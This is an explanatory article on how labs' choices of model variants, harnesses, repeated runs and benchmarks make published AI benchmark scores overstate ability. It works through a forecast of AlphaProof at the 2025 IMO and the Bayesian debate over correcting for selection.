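# Selection effects in published AI benchmark results

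## What choices does a lab make before outsiders see a benchmark score?

Companies that build artificial intelligence, known in the field as labs, test their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. When a lab launches a model, it chooses some of the results to publish, and customers, investors, journalists and regulators use them to judge what the model can do. If labs are more likely to publish strong results than weak ones, their models will look better than they are, even when every published number is accurate. The size of this distortion, called a selection effect, depends on what happens between the end of training and the launch.

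### How a score comes about

GPQA Diamond, a benchmark that appears in many launch announcements, has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 reports of faults in real software. The model has to change the code to fix each fault, and automated tests check whether the change works. The score on both benchmarks is normally the percentage of tasks the model gets right.

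Producing a benchmark score takes a series of decisions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks itself, goes through them step by step in an essay on why benchmarking is hard. Whoever runs the test writes the prompt that puts each question to the model and sets the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. For tasks with many steps, the model also needs a harness, the software that supplies prompts, tools and memory during the test. A marking program then compares the model's answer with the key or runs tests on the code it wrote.

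Some of these decisions matter far more than others. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, its average scores on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80%. Chance could explain that spread, since each question is worth half a point. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness shifted scores by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

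Two runs of the same model with the same settings rarely give identical results. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and usually picks each one partly at random from the likely candidates. Some variation remains even at a temperature of zero, which should remove the randomness, because hardware rounding and the way a server groups its requests can still change some choices. In a long task, one early difference can lead to a quite different solution attempt. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature on SWE-bench Verified, ten times each. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and temperature zero did not shrink the gap. Buran and Čadek (2026), in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found that repeated runs often vary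 more than they would if each task were a separate toss of a weighted coin.

The computing resources available during a test also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports a 6-point gap on another coding benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, between runs with strict limits on memory and processing power and runs with no limits. The model, harness and tasks stayed the same.

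### From training to launch

An imaginary model called Heron has three variants, with final tuning for conversation, long reasoning and coding respectively. Lab staff run each variant on twelve benchmarks with two harnesses, repeating every combination five times. This produces 360 scores, of which the launch page will show eight.

A lab has to choose which variant of a model to sell, and reporting that variant's scores is hard to object to. Buyers are misled when the lab reports the coding variant's score for coding and the conversation variant's score for conversation, and they assume that one model earned both. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, described something like this for Meta's Llama 4 models of 2025. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes an interview in which he said that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.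 Some public leaderboards have also let developers test several variants privately before showing one.

A lab also chooses which benchmarks to report. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, counted 231 different benchmarks in the announcements that eleven developers made in 2025, and they think it unlikely that the highlighted ones reflect everything a lab runs internally. Heron's lab leaves out four of its twelve benchmarks, perhaps for ordinary reasons. When all the leading models score above 90% on a test, buyers learn very little from another such score, and some tests are expensive to run. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) suggests this kind of reason for the missing scores of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 on MMLU, an older general-knowledge test, but says a developer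 may also leave out a benchmark for strategic reasons.

Heron's score could easily differ more between its two harnesses than among its three variants. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small, unfamiliar video games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) pointed out that Astra still reached 96.7% in the second harness with its reasoning effort set to none. OpenAI must have known that the harness could make a large difference, since its July post, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), describes the same kind of change for an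 earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Both of Astra's scores are correct. The lower one is the one to compare with other models' scores in the standard harness, and the higher one is closer to what Astra can do with software that suits it. Researchers call getting the best performance out of a model elicitation, and a lab has good reason to put more effort into it for its own model than for a rival's. Elicitation goes too far when staff adjust the prompts on the same questions that produce the reported score, because they are then fitting the prompts to the test. In its guidance for outside testers, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation".

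Next, the lab chooses how to turn repeated runs into one score. If the five runs of one variant on one benchmark gave 61%, 62%, 63%, 63% and 66%, the lab could report the average, 63%, or the best run, 66%, which is three points higher for the same model. *Lita* (2025), a paper on simple harnesses for coding, openly reports the highest of four runs as its score on SWE-bench Verified, citing variation in results even at temperature zero.

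A lab can also count a task as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds, a measure called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. This can change a score far more than picking the best run. One model in the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 52.9% within five, but only 15.5% on all five. Readers can allow for this if they know k, but it is harder to allow for runs or variants that a lab tested and did not disclose. Under the International Network's guidance, testers should keep a record of the settings they tried and discarded, which outsiders would need to account for those undisclosed attempts.

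Finally, the lab decides which of the remaining scores to put on the launch page, which to put in a long technical document, which to leave unpublished, and when to publish. A lab with a middling score can wait for a better version of the model. It can also release a new benchmark alongside the model. *VERA-MH* (2026), which introduces a test of chatbots for mental health, accepts that there are good reasons for a joint release, such as when the new model has outgrown the old tests, but adds that it can also signal superiority over competitors, especially if the new model scores highest because its maker could tune it for the test.

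Labs have few settled conventions to follow in making these choices. As late as January 2026, the US standards agency NIST, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible tests as "only beginning to emerge". So most of the scores the public reads at a launch are self-reported, meaning that the model's developer both measured and published them.

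### What the filter does to the evidence

A woman bakes 100 loaves of bread, and 50 of them turn out well. She gives the family next door 40 of the good loaves and 5 of the bad ones. Although she never lies to them, the family concludes that she succeeds 89% of the time, because 40 of the 45 loaves they ate were good. Her true success rate is 50%.

The family went wrong because the quality of a loaf, which they wanted to judge, also affected whether they got to taste it. A selection effect is a distortion that arises in this way, when a process related to what we want to know filters what we observe. If she had chosen the loaves by the weather, 45 of them would have been a good sample.

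The two percentages differ because one is a conditional probability. The probability of A given B is the share of cases where B happened in which A happened too. The probability that a loaf is good is 50 out of 100, but it rises to 40 out of 45 given that she took the loaf next door.

We need three more terms to apply this to Heron. The publication rule is the probability that a lab publishes a result, as a function of how good the result is. For the baker, it was 80% for a good loaf and 10% for a bad one. An unconditional estimate is an estimate of how a system performs, whether or not anyone publishes the result. A conditional estimate is an estimate of how the system performed, given that its developer published the result. If the publication rule favours strong results, the conditional estimate is higher.

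A buyer who wants to know how well Heron will do at work needs the unconditional estimate, and has to infer it from published scores. Someone predicting the score a lab will announce, as one forecaster did before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, needs the conditional estimate.

Selection is separate from two other well-known faults in benchmark scores, both of which Heron's lab could still have if it published all 360 scores. One is contamination, where the training data contained the test questions and the model may recall the answers instead of working them out. The other is errors in the answer key. Baack and colleagues cite a review by the research organisation FutureHouse, which found that published studies contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular benchmark.

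### Why labs select, and what holds them back

Labs write launch material to attract customers and investors. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) observes that labs advertise with benchmarks and users choose models by them. The paper also criticises releases for omitting confidence intervals, the margins of error that help readers judge whether a gain could be due to chance. Without these intervals, a two-point lead can win business even if it would disappear in a second run. Anthropic, itself a lab, advises scepticism about leads below three points on coding benchmarks of this type until the test conditions are known to match.

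But labs also have reputations to protect. Once Heron is on sale, outsiders can run the published benchmarks themselves, and they would probably soon expose an invented number. People also notice missing context. OpenAI gave Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in the introduction to its launch page. ARC Prize published that figure together with the 62.7%, and the programmer Simon Willison set the two side by side on his weblog. Many readers will have missed this, because a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol had already spread, and the 7.8% came from the standard harness. TNW later acknowledged that its launch coverage had made that comparison without the caveat.

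Outside checks of this kind work for only some of a lab's choices. Anyone with access to Heron can run the four benchmarks that the lab left out, but outsiders can't test the two variants it never released or tell from a published score how many attempts came before it. A lab can therefore make itself look better without reporting anything false, by publishing only its favorable scores.

Lawrence Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), an essay in *Asterisk*, is an early criticism of how AI labs present benchmark results. Chan, a safety researcher who works on model evaluations, discussed models that labs have long since replaced. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU, using a prompt that made the model reason step by step. The rival models in the comparison had no such prompt, and GPT-4o scored 87.2% when prompted the same way they were. The announcement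 also covered only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had reported for Claude 3 Opus. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o did worse than Opus on the other four, but he offered no evidence that it did.

Chan did not attribute all of this to deceit. Anthropic had compared Opus with year-old scores for GPT-4 when a better version was already available, but he thought this was not unreasonable, since it is hard for one lab to keep track of another's models. He also found that specific claims about benchmark performance were "almost always correct", and thought the problem was the headlines that labs based on them.

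In another of Chan's cases, a lab's analysis may have made its model look less capable. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 could help people with five stages of making a biological weapon. By Chan's account, experts with access to the model did better at all five stages and students did better at three, yet OpenAI reported no statistically significant effect. It treated the stages as five unrelated tests, which meant a stricter threshold for significance at each stage. Chan argued that the stages were parts of a single task and that the combined effect was significant. A lab with a product to sell may prefer the weaker result when the ability being tested is dangerous.

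## Why can an estimate of a system's ability be too low for the result a lab publishes?

Before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI tried to predict how well AI systems would do on its problems. He could judge the systems by their past results, but he acknowledged in a footnote that he had no good way to judge which new results their developers would publish. This difficulty affects almost any forecast of a published score.

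The IMO is a yearly contest for school pupils. Contestants sit two exams of four and a half hours, each with three problems, and must prove their answers. Graders give each solution up to seven points, so a perfect score is 42. Roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold, which in most years takes five complete solutions.

### The forecast and its footnote

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had the best record of any AI system at the time. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. At the 2024 IMO it solved three problems, and AlphaGeometry 2, a companion system for geometry, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points, one short of gold. But AlphaProof had help that no contestant gets, because experts translated its problems into Lean by hand and each of its solutions took two to three days of computing (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level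 formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*).

Epoch AI (2025) gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold at the 2025 IMO. Burnham based this estimate on which problems might come up. The two that AlphaProof had failed in 2024 were both in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, where a solution often needs an original idea. Only three of the previous ten IMOs had contained two combinatorics problems that hard. If the 2025 exam had one or none, AlphaProof could plausibly solve the other five problems without any new ability. Hubert and colleagues at Google later reported evidence of this weakness in combinatorics. With extra training on each problem, AlphaProof solved about three quarters of past IMO problems in algebra and number theory but only a fifth of those in combinatorics.

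This reasoning is about the system and the exam, not about what Google would choose to publish. Yet Burnham's odds applied only if Google released AlphaProof's results. He had noticed that Google had said little about AlphaProof since the 2024 IMO, even though two other famous contests had taken place, and he thought it might stay quiet again.

Burnham wrote in footnote 12 that Google might release the results only if they were impressive, and that he "wasn't sure how to account for this selection effect". His numbers were closer to unconditional estimates for the best system of this kind that Google had, so they were "probably biased low" as estimates conditional on release.

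His 70% could have been exactly right as the chance that AlphaProof would perform at gold level, so this is not necessarily an admission that he had underrated the system. The figure is too low only as an estimate of the chance of gold given that Google has released a result. If Google is more likely to release a gold than a failure, a release is itself evidence of a gold.

### From 70% to 85%

The size of the correction depends on Google's publication rule, which outsiders don't know. Suppose Google would publish a gold-medal result with probability 95% and any lesser result with probability 40%. These rates are invented, but the second should be well above zero, since Google announced a silver-medal result in 2024.

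In 1,000 hypothetical contests like this one, AlphaProof wins gold in 700, and Google releases 665 of those results. It falls short of gold in the other 300, and Google releases 120 of those results. The public hears about 785 contests, and AlphaProof wins gold in 665 of them, or 85%.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer. It is simplest when written with odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. With G for gold and R for release, the rule is:

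$$\frac{P(G \mid R)}{P(\text{not } G \mid R)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(R \mid G)}{P(R \mid \text{not } G)}$$

The odds of gold before any release are 0.70 / 0.30, or about 2.33 to 1. The last fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.38. Multiplying them gives odds of 5.54 to 1, which is a probability of 85%.

Only the ratio of the two release rates matters in the formula. If Google were five times as secretive, and released 19% of golds and 8% of other results, a released result would still be gold 85% of the time. If it released both equally often, the ratio would be 1 and the 70% would need no correction. If it never released anything short of gold, every released result would be gold however weak AlphaProof was, so knowing mathematics wouldn't help a forecaster predict the released result.

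With the same rates, the correction adds the most percentage points to estimates in the middle of the range. An estimate of 50% rises to 70%, while one of 95% rises only to 98%. Burnham also gave AlphaProof a 5% chance of impressing him with its creativity. The correction would raise this to 11%, an increase of only six points but more than double the original estimate.

The calculation also works backwards. A reader who took Burnham's 70% as truly conditional and accepted the invented rates would conclude that AlphaProof had only a 50% chance of performing at gold level. The footnote therefore changes the implied chance by 20 percentage points.

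The gap between the real rates depends on why Google might have stayed silent. Burnham suggested that it may have stopped investing in AlphaProof because the project was relatively academic. If so, Google might have published nothing however well the system did, and the two rates would have been close. He also suggested that further progress may have been too expensive or infeasible. In that case, Google would have been silent because it had nothing impressive to show, and the correction should be larger.

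### Three wordings of the same question

"Will AlphaProof win gold?" can mean at least three things, and with the invented rates each has its own answer.

| Wording | Probability | 70% as an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will AlphaProof perform at gold level, whether or not Google publishes the result? | 70% | Right |
| If Google publishes an AlphaProof result, will it be gold? | 85% | Too low |
| Will Google announce a gold for AlphaProof? | 66.5% | Too high |

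For a gold to be announced, the system must win it and the lab must decide to release it, so the probability is 0.70 × 0.95, or 66.5%. This can never be higher than the chance of winning gold, and it depends heavily on how secretive the lab is. If the lab released 19% of golds and 8% of other results, the chance of an announced gold would fall to 13%, although 85% of released results would still be golds.

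Forecasters should therefore raise a forecast to account for selective publication when the question assumes a result will be published, as in "What score will the launch page show?", but not in every case. If the question resolves to "no" when the lab publishes nothing, the forecast should be lower than the estimate of ability alone would suggest, possibly far lower.

### The best of several results

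A forecast can also be too low even if every lab publishes all its results. People often want to know the best score that any system will achieve, and the expected score of the strongest system is usually lower than that.

If two systems are each equally likely to score 50% or 70% on a test, independently of each other, each has an expected score of 60%. The better score is 70% unless both systems score 50%, which happens a quarter of the time, so the expected best score is 65%. This is higher than 60% because whichever system we pick in advance, the other will sometimes beat it.

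In general, if X₁ to Xₙ are the uncertain scores of n systems and E stands for the expected value:

$$E[\max(X_1, \dots, X_n)] \ge \max(E[X_1], \dots, E[X_n])$$

The best score is always at least as high as any particular system's score, so its average is at least as high as that system's average. The two averages are equal only if that system is certain to come first or tie for first.

If five systems have independent scores from the same normal distribution (the bell curve), the expected top score is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The gap is 0.56 standard deviations for two systems and 1.54 for ten. If each of the five systems has an expected score of 60% and a standard deviation of 5 points, the expected top score is about 66%. Including a weaker system also raises the expected top score. With one system expected to score 60% and another 57%, both with a standard deviation of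 5 points, it is 61.6%.

Systems' scores on the same exam are correlated, because a harder exam lowers all of them. If the correlation between each pair of the five systems' scores were 0.5, the gap would shrink from 1.16 standard deviations to 0.82. The correlation appears to have been strong at the 2025 IMO, where the AI systems that reached gold all solved the same five problems and failed to solve the sixth.

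Burnham allowed for this in his forecast for large language models, the general-purpose text models behind chatbots. He gave a 60% chance that at least one of them would solve three problems, so his forecast was already about the best of the group. The same effect arises when a lab tests several variants and publishes the top score.

### What the labs announced

The contest took place on 15 and 16 July on Australia's Sunshine Coast. OpenAI announced its result that Saturday, soon after the closing ceremony, and Google followed on Monday. Each company used an experimental language model, and both models scored 35 points, the threshold for gold. According to Scientific American, only 26 of the 630 human contestants did better.

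OpenAI ran its test without the IMO's involvement. By its own account, quoted in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently and then agreed unanimously on the scores. The company posted the proofs online. It said the model worked under the contestants' time limits with no tools or internet access, and that it would not release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months.

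IMO coordinators graded the answers from Google's model by the same criteria they use for contestants. The model, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, explores several possible solutions in parallel before it answers. It worked in ordinary language from start to finish, within the time limit. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that Google also gave the model a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints on how to approach the IMO.

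Language models did much better than Burnham had expected. He had given only a 5% chance that one of them would either find a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6, normally the two hardest, and both models solved problem 3. But they had some luck with the exam. In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), a collection of reactions, Burnham points out that over 15% of human contestants solved problem 3, more than in any of the previous ten years.

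Burnham made the fuller case a few weeks later in Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. The five problems the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and problem 6 was rated 50. Since 2000, only one other IMO had included so many problems rated 25 or below. Burnham concluded that earlier systems could already solve problems of this kind, and that the new models were mainly more reliable.

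Independent tests by MathArena provide some support for this. MathArena ran publicly available models on the same six problems, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved problem 3 when given four tries. An outsider could therefore have seen this ability in a public model without selective publication. However, none of the public models tested solved problem 1, which both experimental models solved.

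An outsider who judges by public models may also start from an unconditional estimate that is too low, and correcting for the publication rule won't fix that. OpenAI's Noam Brown wrote after the announcement that people at a leading lab usually know what the best models can do months before anyone else. One contest is not enough to tell how much of Burnham's miss came from easy problems, fast progress or knowledge that only the lab had.

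### Why nobody could score the 70%

Burnham's 70% was about AlphaProof, but Google won its gold with Gemini. The company does not appear to have ever published an AlphaProof score for the 2025 IMO. Luong and Lockhart mention AlphaProof's 2024 result, but about its later work they say only that Google continues to make progress on it. The detailed account by Hubert and colleagues, published in *Nature* four months after the 2025 contest, presents the 2024 IMO as AlphaProof's test on a live competition. In April 2026, *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* still credited AlphaProof only with its 2024 silver.

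Google continued this line of work, although the 2025 score is missing. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) includes a test of a slightly updated AlphaProof on a different set of problems. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that a newer system solved nine of the 353 open problems it tried from mathematician Paul Erdős's collection.

How this gap affects the forecast depends on whether the forecast is read as conditional. Burnham made it conditional on Google releasing AlphaProof's results. Google didn't release them, so the conditional forecast was neither right nor wrong. If the 70% is read as an unconditional estimate, the question could have a correct answer, but only if Google ran AlphaProof on the problems, and then only Google would know it.

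Google did not announce a gold for AlphaProof. A common way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The corrected forecast of 66.5% would have scored 0.44, and an uncorrected 70% would have scored 0.49. A forecaster could therefore have judged AlphaProof's ability perfectly and still scored worse than someone who always answers 50%.

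My invented release rate of 95% now looks too high as well.

An AlphaProof gold would have added little to Google's announcement, because Gemini, the product Google sold, had already reached gold in ordinary language and within the time limit. Suppose AlphaProof had a 70% chance of gold, and Google would publish its result 20% of the time after a gold and 5% of the time otherwise. A published result would then be gold about 90% of the time, but the chance that Google would publish an AlphaProof gold at all would be only 14%.

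Another company's system can serve as a weak substitute. Harmonic's Aristotle also writes proofs in Lean, and Burnham had said that his reasoning broadly applied to any system of this type. *Aristotle* (2025) reports machine-checked solutions to the first five problems, after staff had translated the problems by hand. This suggests that the exam was within reach of such systems, so it counts a little in favour of the 70%. But Harmonic also chose to publish its result, and the public would have been less likely to hear about a similar system that failed.

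### Teams that withdraw unnoticed

The mathematician Terence Tao, a former IMO gold medallist, responded to the announcements on Mastodon. He wrote that an AI system's apparent ability can vary enormously with the resources and assistance it gets and with "how one reports their results". He asked readers to imagine different rules for a human team. The students might get days for each problem, or calculators and textbooks, or hints from their team leader. The leader might collect six solutions to each problem and submit only the best.

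Tao's last example is the selection effect from Burnham's footnote. If no student finds a satisfactory solution, the leader "silently withdraws from the competition without their participation ever being noted". *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces the full text, in which Tao also warns against simple comparisons without "a controlled test methodology that was not self-selected by the competing teams". He said he would not comment on self-reported results unless the company had disclosed its method before the contest, and added that his remarks were not directed at any single result.

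Choosing the best solution and withdrawing after a failure both distort the evidence, but only the first improves a team's performance. If each of six students has an independent 30% chance of solving a problem, and the leader can recognise a correct proof, the team will submit a correct proof 88% of the time, although no single student has improved. If ten teams each have a 30% chance of gold and those that miss it all withdraw, the public will hear of three teams on average, all with gold medals.

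*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts Tao's objections but argues that they matter mainly for comparing models, since nearly all high school students would still score zero with most of the help he lists. This is a fair point about ability, because choosing the best of many attempts works only if at least one succeeds, and anyone can read the proofs the two companies posted. It doesn't help a forecaster who needs to know how many other systems tried and failed.

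IMO president Gregor Dolinar confirmed Google's 35 points and praised the clarity of its solutions. But in a statement quoted by The Sizzle, an Australian newsletter, he said that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing power a company had used, whether any humans had been involved and whether anyone could reproduce the results.

Small details of method can matter a great deal at this level. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* (2025) gives the example of problem 4, where the coordinator would call it cheating if the number 6 appeared anywhere in the prompt. The meaning of "official" is also in dispute. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by someone who attended, argues that checking answers with a few individual coordinators is very different from grading endorsed by everyone in charge of the contest.

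Google's proofs were correct whichever view one takes of the grading, but it's unclear who else took part. In their announcement, Luong and Lockhart describe Google as one of an "inaugural cohort" of companies whose results the coordinators graded. They don't name the others, so a reader can't tell whether another company entered, did badly and decided to say nothing.

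## What does a published score say about ability when weak scores go unpublished?

Someone reading a launch page knows a model's score and wants to estimate the model's ability. If the lab would have withheld a weaker score, the reader should often adjust the published one downward. But under some conditions this selection makes no difference to the estimate, and statisticians have argued about those conditions since the 1990s.

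### The average published score

The simplest publication rule is a cutoff. Suppose labs test a large number of models on one benchmark, and the scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points. Labs publish every score above 55% and none below it. This formula gives the average published score:

$$E[S \mid S > c] = \mu + \sigma \, \frac{\varphi(\alpha)}{1 - \Phi(\alpha)}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{c - \mu}{\sigma}$$

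In this example, scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ = 50% and standard deviation σ = 10 points, and only scores above a cutoff of 55% are published. The cutoff is α = 0.5 standard deviations above the mean. The standard normal curve has height φ(α) = 0.352 there, and the area to the right is 1 − Φ(α) = 0.309. Dividing the height by the area gives 1.14, so published scores average 50 + 10 × 1.14 = 61.4%. For unpublished scores, we divide the height by the area to the left, 0.691, and subtract, which gives an average of 50 − 10 × 0.51 = 44.9%.

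The cutoff also narrows the standard deviation of published scores to 5.2 points, so the models look both better and more alike than they are. With a cutoff of 65%, the published average would rise to 69.4%, but labs would publish only 7% of their scores. If labs kept the cutoff at 55% but also published a fifth of the scores below it, the average would fall to 56.3%.

The published average is 61.4% rather than 50% because weak scores go unpublished. This gap would remain even if benchmarks measured ability perfectly and every published score were exactly right, so subtracting 11.4 points from each score would be a mistake. To judge a single score, a reader needs to know how much of it was luck.

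### Luck and the winner's curse

A score is the sum of ability and noise. Ability here means the average score a model would get over many runs with the same settings, and noise is the difference between one run's score and that average. Suppose ability varies across models with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 8 points, and noise has a standard deviation of 4 points. Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, scores 72%.

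Heron might have an ability of 76% and have been unlucky, or an ability of 68% and have been lucky. Luck of either kind is equally common, but models with an ability of 68% are more common than models with 76%. The best estimate is therefore below 72%. When ability and noise are both normal, it is a weighted average of the score and the mean of all models:

$$E[\theta \mid s] = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(s - m) = 60 + \frac{64}{64 + 16} \times 12 = 69.6$$

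In this formula θ is ability, s is the score, m and τ are the mean and standard deviation of ability, and σ is now the standard deviation of the noise. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage because it pulls the score towards the mean. The estimate of 69.6% still has a standard deviation of 3.6 points.

Readers who skip the adjustment are subject to the winner's curse, the tendency of scores selected for being high to overstate ability. For example, if labs publish only scores of 70% or more, the published scores average 74.5%. The models with published scores have an average ability of 71.6%, and the 2.9-point difference is due to luck.

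Shrinkage removes all of this bias. Putting 74.5 into the formula gives 71.6, although the cutoff of 70% appears nowhere in it.

### Why the publication rule can cancel

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution that describes what someone believes about a quantity before seeing the data. Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior, which describes what they should believe afterwards. If π(θ) is the prior for ability, f(s | θ) is the probability of a score given ability, and r(s) is the publication rule, then the posterior for a published score is:

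$$p(\theta \mid s, \text{published}) = \frac{\pi(\theta)\, f(s \mid \theta)\, r(s)}{\int \pi(t)\, f(s \mid t)\, r(s)\, dt} = \frac{\pi(\theta)\, f(s \mid \theta)}{\int \pi(t)\, f(s \mid t)\, dt}$$

The integral adds up the same product over every possible ability t. Because the reader knows s, the publication rule r(s) is the same number in the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.

Withholding low scores doesn't change what a high score indicates about a model's ability. Suppose labs test 100 strong models and 100 weak ones, and 80 of the strong models and 20 of the weak ones get a high score. If labs publish every high score, 80% of the published high scores belong to strong models, whether or not they also publish the low ones. If labs publish only half of the high scores from each group, the public sees 40 from strong models and 10 from weak ones, so the share from strong models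 is still 80%.

This is consistent with the AlphaProof example, where a release raised the chance of gold because the forecaster didn't know the result. Once the result is public, we learn nothing more about ability from the lab's decision to release it, as long as the lab based that decision on the score alone.

The statistician Philip Dawid pointed out in 1994 that a Bayesian posterior is the same whether someone chose the quantity of interest in advance or picked it out because the data looked impressive. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, quotes his reason, that Bayesian posteriors are "already fully conditioned on the data".

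The cancellation requires that publication depend only on the score and that the prior describe every system labs might have tested, including those the public never hears of.

### Why people find this surprising

Classical statistics requires a correction in the same situation. A classical 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. If researchers report only the repetitions with striking results, the reported intervals can miss the true value far more than 5% of the time. A Bayesian with a vague prior can get almost the same interval from the same data, so it seems strange that only the classical statistician should have to correct for selection.

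Senn showed by simulation that the result holds. In each run he drew ten true values from a normal distribution with variance 1 and added noise with variance 4 to produce ten observed values. In 500 runs he picked one of the ten pairs at random, and in another 500 he picked the pair with the highest observed value. He then fitted a line to each group to predict the true value from the observed one. The theoretical slope is 0.2 for both lines, and he got 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners. The winners had higher observed and true values on average, but a given observed value implied the same true value in both groups.

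Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, explains that a prior contains far more information than people realise, and describes priors that are vague about one quantity as "infinitely informative about themselves". Someone who states that ability is normal with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 8 points is claiming to know what a histogram of thousands of models' true abilities would look like. The scores of nine other models in the same test add nothing to that knowledge.

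Few people know that much about AI models. Senn's remedy is a hierarchical prior, which has more than one level. For benchmarks, each lab could have its own average ability, and its models could vary around that average. Suppose that half of the variance in ability lies between labs and half within them. If Heron scores 72% and the same lab's nine other models average 58%, the estimate for Heron falls from 69.6% to 67.8%. If the nine average 66%, it rises to 69.9%. The other scores now matter because they are evidence of how good the lab is. Once they are known, the fact that Heron's score was the highest still doesn't change the estimate.

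In a comment accompanying Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, Dawid himself warned Bayesians that selection can leave the answer's sensitivity to the prior "enormously inflated", and that a convenient standard prior may lead to conclusions "you simply should not believe".

### What happens after a weak score

*Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (Yekutieli, 2008) argues that Dawid's result covers only one way selection can work. In its example, students' ability has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their observed performance is their ability plus noise with the same standard deviation, and those who score above 0 go to college. A professor who meets a student with a score of 1 should estimate the student's ability at 0.5, as ordinary shrinkage implies. But in a different version of the problem, with the same score and cutoff, Yekutieli's estimate is only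 0.10.

García Rasines, in *Notes. Week 5*, a set of lecture notes, describes the two versions as procedures for generating data. In the professor's version, a student who scores below the cutoff drops out, and a new student with a new ability takes the place. In the other version the student stays, and only the score is drawn again until it passes. Yekutieli calls ability "random" in the professor's version and "fixed" in the other. For a fixed ability, the posterior needs an extra term:

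$$p(\theta \mid s, \text{published}) \propto \frac{\pi(\theta)\, f(s \mid \theta)}{P(\text{score passes} \mid \theta)}$$

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing by the chance of passing gives more weight to weak students, because every student passes eventually, so a pass is no longer a sign of ability.

For a benchmark, which version applies depends on what a lab does after a weak score. If the lab publishes nothing about the model, the professor's version applies, and the estimate of 69.6% for Heron holds. If the lab reruns the same model until it scores 70% or more and publishes only that run, the other version applies. With the same prior and noise, a published 72% would then imply an ability of about 61%, barely above the average for all models. This is an extreme case, since a model with an ability of 60% would need about 160 runs on average to reach 70%.

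*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for product experiments at Meta. If a company tests many different changes and launches the ones that do well, a Bayesian can estimate the effects of the launched changes without a correction, and the paper includes a short proof. If the company tests one change several times and keeps only the tests that went well, the estimate needs a correction.

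Statisticians still disagree about whether to correct for selection in some cases. Senn treated the drugs in his example as random draws. Yekutieli argues that specific drugs have fixed effects, and in a version with two drugs that score 0 and 2, he cuts the estimate for the better one from 0.4 to 0.16. The question seems easier for benchmarks because the answer depends on what the lab discarded. A reader should correct for discarded runs of the same model, but not for discarded unrelated models, because the prior already accounts for those.

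### Where readers go wrong

The cancellation works only if the prior covers all the models that labs tested, but outsiders mostly see published scores. Suppose a reader sees only scores of 70% or more and fits the prior to those. These scores average 74.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points, which is slightly less than noise alone would produce. The reader would conclude that all models are equally able and that every difference between their scores is luck. Shrinkage would then pull Heron's 72% up to 74.5% instead of down to 69.6%.

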